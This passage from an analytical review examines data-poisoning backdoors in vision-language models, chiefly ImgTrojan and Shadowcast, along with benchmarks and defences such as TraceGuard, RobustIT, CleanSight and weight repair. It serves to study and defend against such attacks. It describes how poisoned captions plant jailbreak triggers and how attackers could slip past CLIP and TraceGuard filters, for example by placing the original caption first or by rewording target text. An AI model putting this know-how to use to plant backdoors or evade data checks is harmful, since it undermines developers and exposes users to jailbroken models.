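The model poisoned with the AntiGPT prompt became much more vulnerable to typed AntiGPT, which now succeeded 81.2% of the time, while typed hypothetical response succeeded only 12.2% of the time. On the model poisoned with hypothetical response, typed hypothetical response succeeded 22.4% of the time and typed AntiGPT 14.0%. The success rate of pixel-tuned images stayed at 20% on both models. The canvas results ranged from 0% to 100%, but Tao and colleagues warn that they had few images for these tests.

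ImgTrojan infers that poisoning makes a model more vulnerable to the same prompt and leaves its resistance to other prompts unchanged, but the paper's figures for the unpoisoned model don't fit this summary. When typed, the hypothetical response prompt succeeded 69.2% of the time before poisoning and far less often on both poisoned models, including the one trained on that prompt. The typed AntiGPT prompt became more effective on the model trained on it, but its success rate on the other model fell from 48.6% to 14.0%.

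Fine-tuning itself may be part of the reason. Training on clean descriptions reduced harmful answers to direct requests from 21.6% to 8.8%, and it may also have made the model less responsive to typed jailbreaks. Typing both prompts into the clean fine-tuned model would show whether it did, but Tao and colleagues compare the poisoned models only with the original.

### How later work measures backdoors

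*BackdoorVLM*, the benchmark from November 2025, compares 12 attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B under common conditions. It covers five kinds of backdoor behaviour:

- Targeted refusal: the model refuses to answer whenever the trigger appears.
- Malicious injection: it answers normally and then adds a sentence of the attacker's.
- Jailbreak: it complies with harmful requests.
- Concept substitution: it names one thing as another.
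- Perceptual hijack: it answers as though it were looking at a different picture, in this case the Mona Lisa.

For the jailbreak tests, the researchers mixed about 200 poisoned examples with 20,000 clean ones, a rate of roughly 1%. They measured success with and without the trigger. Testing without the trigger shows whether the model has become more compliant in general, a useful control that the main ImgTrojan results lack.

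| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, without trigger | LLaVA-1.5, with trigger | Qwen2.5-VL, without trigger | Qwen2.5-VL, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.6% | – | 7.5% | – |
| Unusual word in the request | 0.0% | 99.7% | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Small patch of noise on the image | 26.1% | 32.3% | 15.4% | 37.2% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole image | 0.0% | 95.4% | 5.6% | 69.0% |
| One whole picture (ImgTrojan) | 0.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
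| Unusual word and patch together | 0.0% | 99.9% | 1.7% | 99.6% |

The researchers simplified ImgTrojan, so its near-perfect scores aren't directly comparable with the much lower original results. They dropped the jailbreak prompt and the two-turn conversation, and trained the model to answer harmful requests directly when given the trigger picture. Their poisoned data therefore contained harmful requests with compliant answers, which the original attack doesn't need. They also added examples in which the model refuses the same kind of request without the trigger, which helps explain the 0.0% in the columns without the trigger. The trigger was a single picture, repeated in all of the roughly 200 poisoned examples.

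The scoring was different too. Every compliant answer in the training data opened with the same phrase of agreement, and every refusal with the same apology. The researchers counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer began with the phrase of agreement, whatever came after it. *PandaGuard* (2025), a study of jailbreaks on text models, tested a similar shortcut that looks for refusal phrases. It consistently gave much higher success rates than language models acting as judges, and its agreement with them was barely above chance. The 99.7% figure therefore shows that LLaVA-1.5 learned to tell the trigger picture from others and change its opening words accordingly. It doesn't measure how harmful the answers were, and it isn't comparable with the original paper's 83.5%.

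The comparison between triggers is more informative because every row is scored the same way. A whole picture works far better than a small patch, probably because models recognise it more easily. When the researchers trained models on a word and a patch together, the word alone was almost as effective as both, and the patch alone did almost nothing. VLMs apparently rely on text when they can, so an attacker who wants a purely visual trigger should use the entire image, as ImgTrojan does.

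*BackdoorVLM* also qualifies the layer experiment's result. With the noise patch as trigger and a poison rate of 5%, training only LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder produced a 97.1% jailbreak rate, the same as training only its language model. A jailbreak backdoor can therefore form outside the language model if the developer doesn't freeze the encoder.

In the same benchmark, Shadowcast had a 0.0% success rate on both models. The researchers tried to make the models call cars bananas, using 200 altered pictures and the usual pixel limit of 8/255. They explain that Shadowcast was meant for swaps between similar things, such as two politicians, and transfers poorly to unrelated ones. The clean data may also have contributed to the failure, because it came largely from collections of everyday photographs, which would include many correctly described cars, whereas a typical fine-tuning set is unlikely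 to contain many photographs of one particular politician.

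## Which defences stop these attacks?

A developer can defend against a poisoning attack by removing the poison before training, training in a way that weakens it, repairing the model afterwards, or checking what users upload. Few researchers have tested any of these defences on Shadowcast or ImgTrojan. The best result comes from a data filter called TraceGuard, which removed all of Shadowcast's poison in one experiment and cut the attack's success rate to almost zero. Most of the evidence on ImgTrojan comes from the paper that introduced it, and suggests that the attack is less resistant to defences than the paper concludes.

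### Filtering ImgTrojan's captions

Developers often filter training data by CLIP similarity, a score from the CLIP model for how well a caption fits an image. Tao and colleagues tested a common rule that discards pairs scoring below 0.3, and 78.07% of their poisoned pairs passed. For this test, they put the jailbreak prompt in front of the picture's original caption, whereas in their main experiments the prompt was the whole caption. Adding the prompt lowered the similarity score by only 0.028 on average, but keeping the original caption made the attack much weaker.

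| Caption of the 92 poisoned pictures | AntiGPT success | Hypothetical response success |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt alone | 83.5% | 28.1% |
| Prompt, then original caption (the version in the filter test) | 17.1% | 3.7% |
| Original caption, then prompt | 48.6% | 22.0% |

The version that passed the filter added about 8 percentage points to the 8.8% baseline of a model fine-tuned without poison when it used AntiGPT, and nothing when it used hypothetical response. Tao and colleagues don't report how the prompt alone scores, but it is unrelated to the picture, so most pairs of the two would probably fail the filter.

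Putting the original caption before the jailbreak prompt may be the more serious threat to a CLIP filter. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens, and the captions in this dataset averaged 230. In most of these pairs CLIP would never reach the jailbreak prompt, so they would probably pass the filter about as often as clean pairs. This version of the attack still succeeded 48.6% of the time with AntiGPT, but ImgTrojan did not test the filter on it.

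ImgTrojan also tests whether a reward model, which scores the quality of a text, can spot toxic captions. Clean pairs scored between −2.55 and 7.73, pairs containing the hypothetical response prompt between −2.96 and 1.54, and pairs containing AntiGPT between −4.10 and 0.11. Because these ranges overlap, the paper concludes that a reward model might not catch every poisoned pair. Flagging every pair below a threshold just above 1.54 would have caught all of them, but it would also have flagged some clean pairs, and the ranges don't show how many.

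Tao and colleagues add an argument from probability. If a filter catches each poisoned pair with a probability of 99%, its chance of missing at least one pair in 100 is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%*

The ImgTrojan paper argues that even a very accurate filter leaves a severe threat, because a single poisoned picture can be enough for the attack to work. In its experiments, one picture was enough only with the AntiGPT prompt. The argument also assumes that the filter misses each poisoned picture independently of the others. However, every poisoned picture in a run carried the same prompt, so a developer who found one could search for its text and delete the rest. An attacker could reword the prompt for each picture, but the paper did not test whether the attack would still work.

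### Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data

Tao and colleagues then took models poisoned with 92 pictures and fine-tuned them again on 10,000 clean samples. The attack's success rate fell from 83.5% to 20.3% for AntiGPT but rose from 28.1% to 39.6% for hypothetical response. When the harmful request came together with the picture, the rate went from 20.3% to 18.9% for AntiGPT and from 0.4% to 28.4% for hypothetical response. They conclude that the attack persists and is hard to erase because only the first of these four rates fell substantially, but that rate is the paper's main result.

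ImgTrojan does not report results for an unpoisoned model given the same clean tuning, so it is unclear how much of the remaining harm comes from the poison. The clean samples came from LLaVA's own instruction data, and the tuning seems to have pulled the models back towards the original LLaVA-1.5. For the AntiGPT model, the BLEU score fell from 6.77 to 2.36, close to the original model's 1.87. Its remaining attack success rate of 20.3% is no higher than the original model's 21.6% on direct requests, so it does not show that the link between picture and prompt survived.

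The evidence that the attack persists is stronger with hypothetical response, because 39.6% is well above both the original model's rate and the 28.4% without the first turn. But the researchers' explanation is that instruction tuning makes a model more conversational and less likely to refuse. If so, instruction tuning would also raise an unpoisoned model's rate.

### Cropping and compressing Shadowcast's pictures

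Shadowcast depends on faint pixel changes, so ordinary image processing might destroy them. Xu and colleagues tested this by training LLaVA-1.5 with random resizing and cropping, a common way to make a model less sensitive to how a picture is framed. The attack remained effective on all four tasks. It became stronger when the attacker applied the same resizing and cropping while preparing the poison, so that the pixel changes also worked on cropped versions.

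JPEG compression was a somewhat better defence. It discards fine detail that people barely notice, and the attacker's changes are detail of this kind. When Xu and colleagues compressed every training picture, Shadowcast still worked on three of the four tasks. They then gave the attacker a smooth mathematical approximation of JPEG, because real JPEG rounds its values, which makes it hard to calculate how a small pixel change will affect the result. With it, the attack's success rates rose in most cases. Both operations are so common that a careful attacker would prepare for them, so a developer shouldn't rely on either.

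The team did not test any defence designed against poisoning. They name two possible defences from work on image classifiers, filtering and adversarial training, but warn that these may not suit how VLMs are trained, may need too much computation and may reduce the model's performance.

### Comparing each pair with its neighbours

A Shadowcast pair looks correct on its own, so Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, look for patterns across the whole dataset. They reason that a few poisoned pairs can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction, and that this shared effect should leave traces in how the pairs relate to one another. Their four-step filter needs a public CLIP model but not the model the developer plans to train.

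1. **Compare neighbours.** For each pair, TraceGuard finds the ten pairs with the most similar images and the ten with the most similar texts. It then checks whether pairs that are close in one respect are also close in the other.
2. **Look for repeated phrases.** It measures how common each phrase is in the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase would make a text more like those of its image neighbours.
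3. **Look for agreement.** These checks give six scores, which TraceGuard combines into five rankings of the dataset. It counts how many rankings place a pair in their top 10%. An unusual but honest pair may rank highly once, while a poisoned pair tends to do so repeatedly.
4. **Choose what to remove.** It finds the point in the best ranking where this agreement falls away. It then adjusts the suspicious set by looking for an uncommon phrase that its members share, or for a sharp gap in their scores.

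One of the neighbour scores is

*S(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ ⟨e(yᵢ), e(yⱼ)⟩*

where *yᵢ* is the text of pair *i*, *e* turns a text into features, and the sum runs over the *k* = 10 pairs whose images are most like image *i*. The angle brackets measure how similar two texts are. A low score means that similar pictures come with different texts.

Another score detected Shadowcast's poison most clearly. It starts from an image-text pair, moves to the pair's image neighbours and then to their text neighbours, and compares the result with taking those steps in the opposite order. The results differ when the image is close to one concept and the text is close to another. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, this score flagged 90% of Shadowcast's poisoned pairs, while CLIP similarity flagged 2%.

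Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with a CLIP similarity filter, VDC and Detect-CLIP. VDC uses a vision-language model to check whether the image and text match, and Detect-CLIP looks for image-text pairs in unusually sparse neighbourhoods. The table shows the results on Shadowcast, including the change in the attack's success rate after training on the filtered data.

| Filter | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in attack success |
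|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0% | 5.18% | −0.17 points |
| VDC | 14% | 23.41% | −0.17 points |
| Detect-CLIP | 50% | 4.97% | +0.50 points |
| TraceGuard | 100% | 7.39% | −97.00 points |

Detect-CLIP removed half the poisoned pairs without weakening the attack. The reported percentages suggest that the dataset contained about 100 poisoned pairs, so about 50 remained. Shadowcast had already exceeded a 95% success rate on its Trump task with that many.

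In a follow-up experiment, TraceGuard reduced Shadowcast's success rate from 97.17% to 0.17%, but accuracy on clean inputs also fell, from 90.17% to 72.00%. The loss of clean training data doesn't explain this drop, because accuracy was still only 69.67% when Li and colleagues removed just the poisoned pairs. The poisoned pairs may themselves improve clean accuracy, since their captions are true and name their subject clearly. Removing random clean pairs instead made the poison a larger share of the data and raised accuracy to 93.00%. This result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

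### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard's result on Shadowcast depends heavily on which public model computes the features. Li and colleagues used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. With two other versions of CLIP, TraceGuard found only 2% and 3% of the poison. SigLIP matched the original result. OpenCLIP found all the poison but also discarded 49.90% of the clean data. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect has no obvious way to choose the right model.

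The researchers also tested TraceGuard against three other attacks adapted by an attacker who knew how it works, but they did not adapt Shadowcast. The closest of the three to Shadowcast is MP-Nav, which also makes a VLM mistake one concept for another. Altering MP-Nav's images to evade the filter reduced the share of poison removed from 100% to 75%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 94.33% to 3.89%. For an attack on image retrieval, splitting the target text between two wordings reduced the share of poison removed from 100% to 12.67% without weakening the attack, and success after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%.

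TraceGuard can also miss small amounts of poison. When Li and colleagues varied the poison rate of the BadCLIP++ attack, TraceGuard discarded 10% of the data but missed all the poison at each of the four rates they tried between zero and 5%. They did not vary Shadowcast's rate, so it is unknown whether TraceGuard would catch 30 or 50 poisoned pairs.

TraceGuard also cannot detect when a dataset is clean. It removed 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of the data in one that combined several sources. The 20% figure matters because instruction data often comes from many sources.

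Li and colleagues cite ImgTrojan but did not include it in their 19 tests. TraceGuard would probably do well against 92 poisoned pictures, since unrelated images would share the same jailbreak prompt. It removed every poisoned pair in a test of another attack that repeats a target phrase. With only one poisoned picture, TraceGuard would have no repetition to detect, although the caption would still look odd beside those of similar pictures. A person reading the captions would notice the jailbreak prompt at once.

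### Defences designed for triggers

Much other work on protecting VLMs deals with backdoors triggered by a pattern added to an image, such as a patch in the corner. Neither Shadowcast nor ImgTrojan uses such a pattern, so defences that work against those backdoors may not stop either attack.

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, change the training itself. Their method, RobustIT, makes random changes to each example, such as flipping the picture, shifting its colours or replacing words with synonyms. It then minimises

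*L + α(‖H(x) − H(A(x))‖² + ‖E(t) − E(A(t))‖²)*

where *L* is the usual training loss, *x* and *t* are the image and the instruction, *A* makes the random changes, *H* and *E* are the trainable parts that process images and text, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty encourages the model to treat the original and the changed version alike, so that it relies less on an exact pattern. RobustIT also suppresses the channels in the connecting layers that respond most strongly, because triggers tend to cause unusually strong responses.

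Xun and colleagues tested a defence against seven trigger attacks on Otter, a small open VLM, with 1% of the training data poisoned. On one set of photographs, the defence cut the strongest attack's success rate from 99.1% to 0.44%. It made training take about 14% longer.

RobustIT was not originally tested against Shadowcast, but Li and colleagues found that it reduced the attack's success rate by 89.5 percentage points. Clean accuracy fell by 13.67 points, less than when they removed the poisoned data. This is the best evidence that a defence built for triggers can also work against an attack that has none. It is unclear why RobustIT worked, since random cropping alone had not stopped Shadowcast.

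RobustIT's random changes seem less likely to stop ImgTrojan, because a flipped or recoloured photograph is still recognisable. The penalty might also teach the model to output the jailbreak prompt for altered copies. But RobustIT also freezes the core of the language model, which could help, because ImgTrojan worked poorly when training could change only the connecting layer. Both points are inferences.

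*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* presents CleanSight, which checks each image a user uploads and leaves the poisoned model unchanged. It uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. When a trigger is present, attention in the middle layers shifts from the question to the image. CleanSight measures the ratio of attention between the image and the question and compares it with the ratios for about 200 clean examples. If the ratio is abnormal, CleanSight blocks the parts of the image that receive the most attention.

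The researchers tested six trigger attacks on LLaVA-1.5, poisoning half of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about pictures, every attack succeeded at least 98.83% of the time without a defence. CleanSight reduced that rate to zero for five attacks and 3.14% for the sixth, while accuracy on clean questions fell by less than three percentage points. It also worked against an attack that blends a faint pattern over the whole image, so it does not need the trigger to be small. Blurring the pictures barely reduced the success rates.

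CleanSight is poorly suited to stopping Shadowcast. A user's photograph of Donald Trump has no added trigger to block, and the model probably produces the wrong name in response to Trump's face itself. CleanSight might work against ImgTrojan if it acted when the user first asks for a description, because the model has to recognise the picture before it can recite the jailbreak prompt. By the second turn, the prompt is already in the conversation as text, so blocking the image may be too late. Ordinary descriptions also require close attention to the image, so the clean examples would have to include requests for them. Nobody has reported testing CleanSight against either attack.

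Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, repair the model's weights after training. They start from the update *ΔW*, the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, and break it down into its main directions. They compared the five largest directions in poisoned models with those in models trained on clean data. Most lay within 30 degrees of a clean direction, but one was consistently more than 70 degrees away. They call such a direction hijacked, and remove it with

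*W(repaired) = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ*

where *W* is the poisoned weight matrix and the columns of *D* are the hijacked directions, defined as those more than 50 degrees from the clean ones. In a test on LLaVA-1.5, this reduced the success rates of six trigger attacks to about zero. The method also worked on the newer Qwen3-VL.

The defender needs the original weights and a few clean examples, but not a fully trained clean model. Two training steps with eight examples each were enough to find almost the same hijacked directions as full training would. The new method left at most 17% of the update's energy, or squared size, in those directions. Four other repair methods, including the further fine-tuning on clean data that Tao and colleagues had tried on ImgTrojan, left at least 93%.

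A developer could apply this repair to either attack without knowing the trigger, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on added patterns. It seems more likely to work on ImgTrojan, because reciting a fixed prompt is very different from describing pictures and might well have its own direction. However, with one poisoned picture among 9,198, that direction might be too weak to appear among the five largest. Shadowcast teaches the model to connect a face with a name, as ordinary captions do, so its effect may be harder to separate from normal learning.
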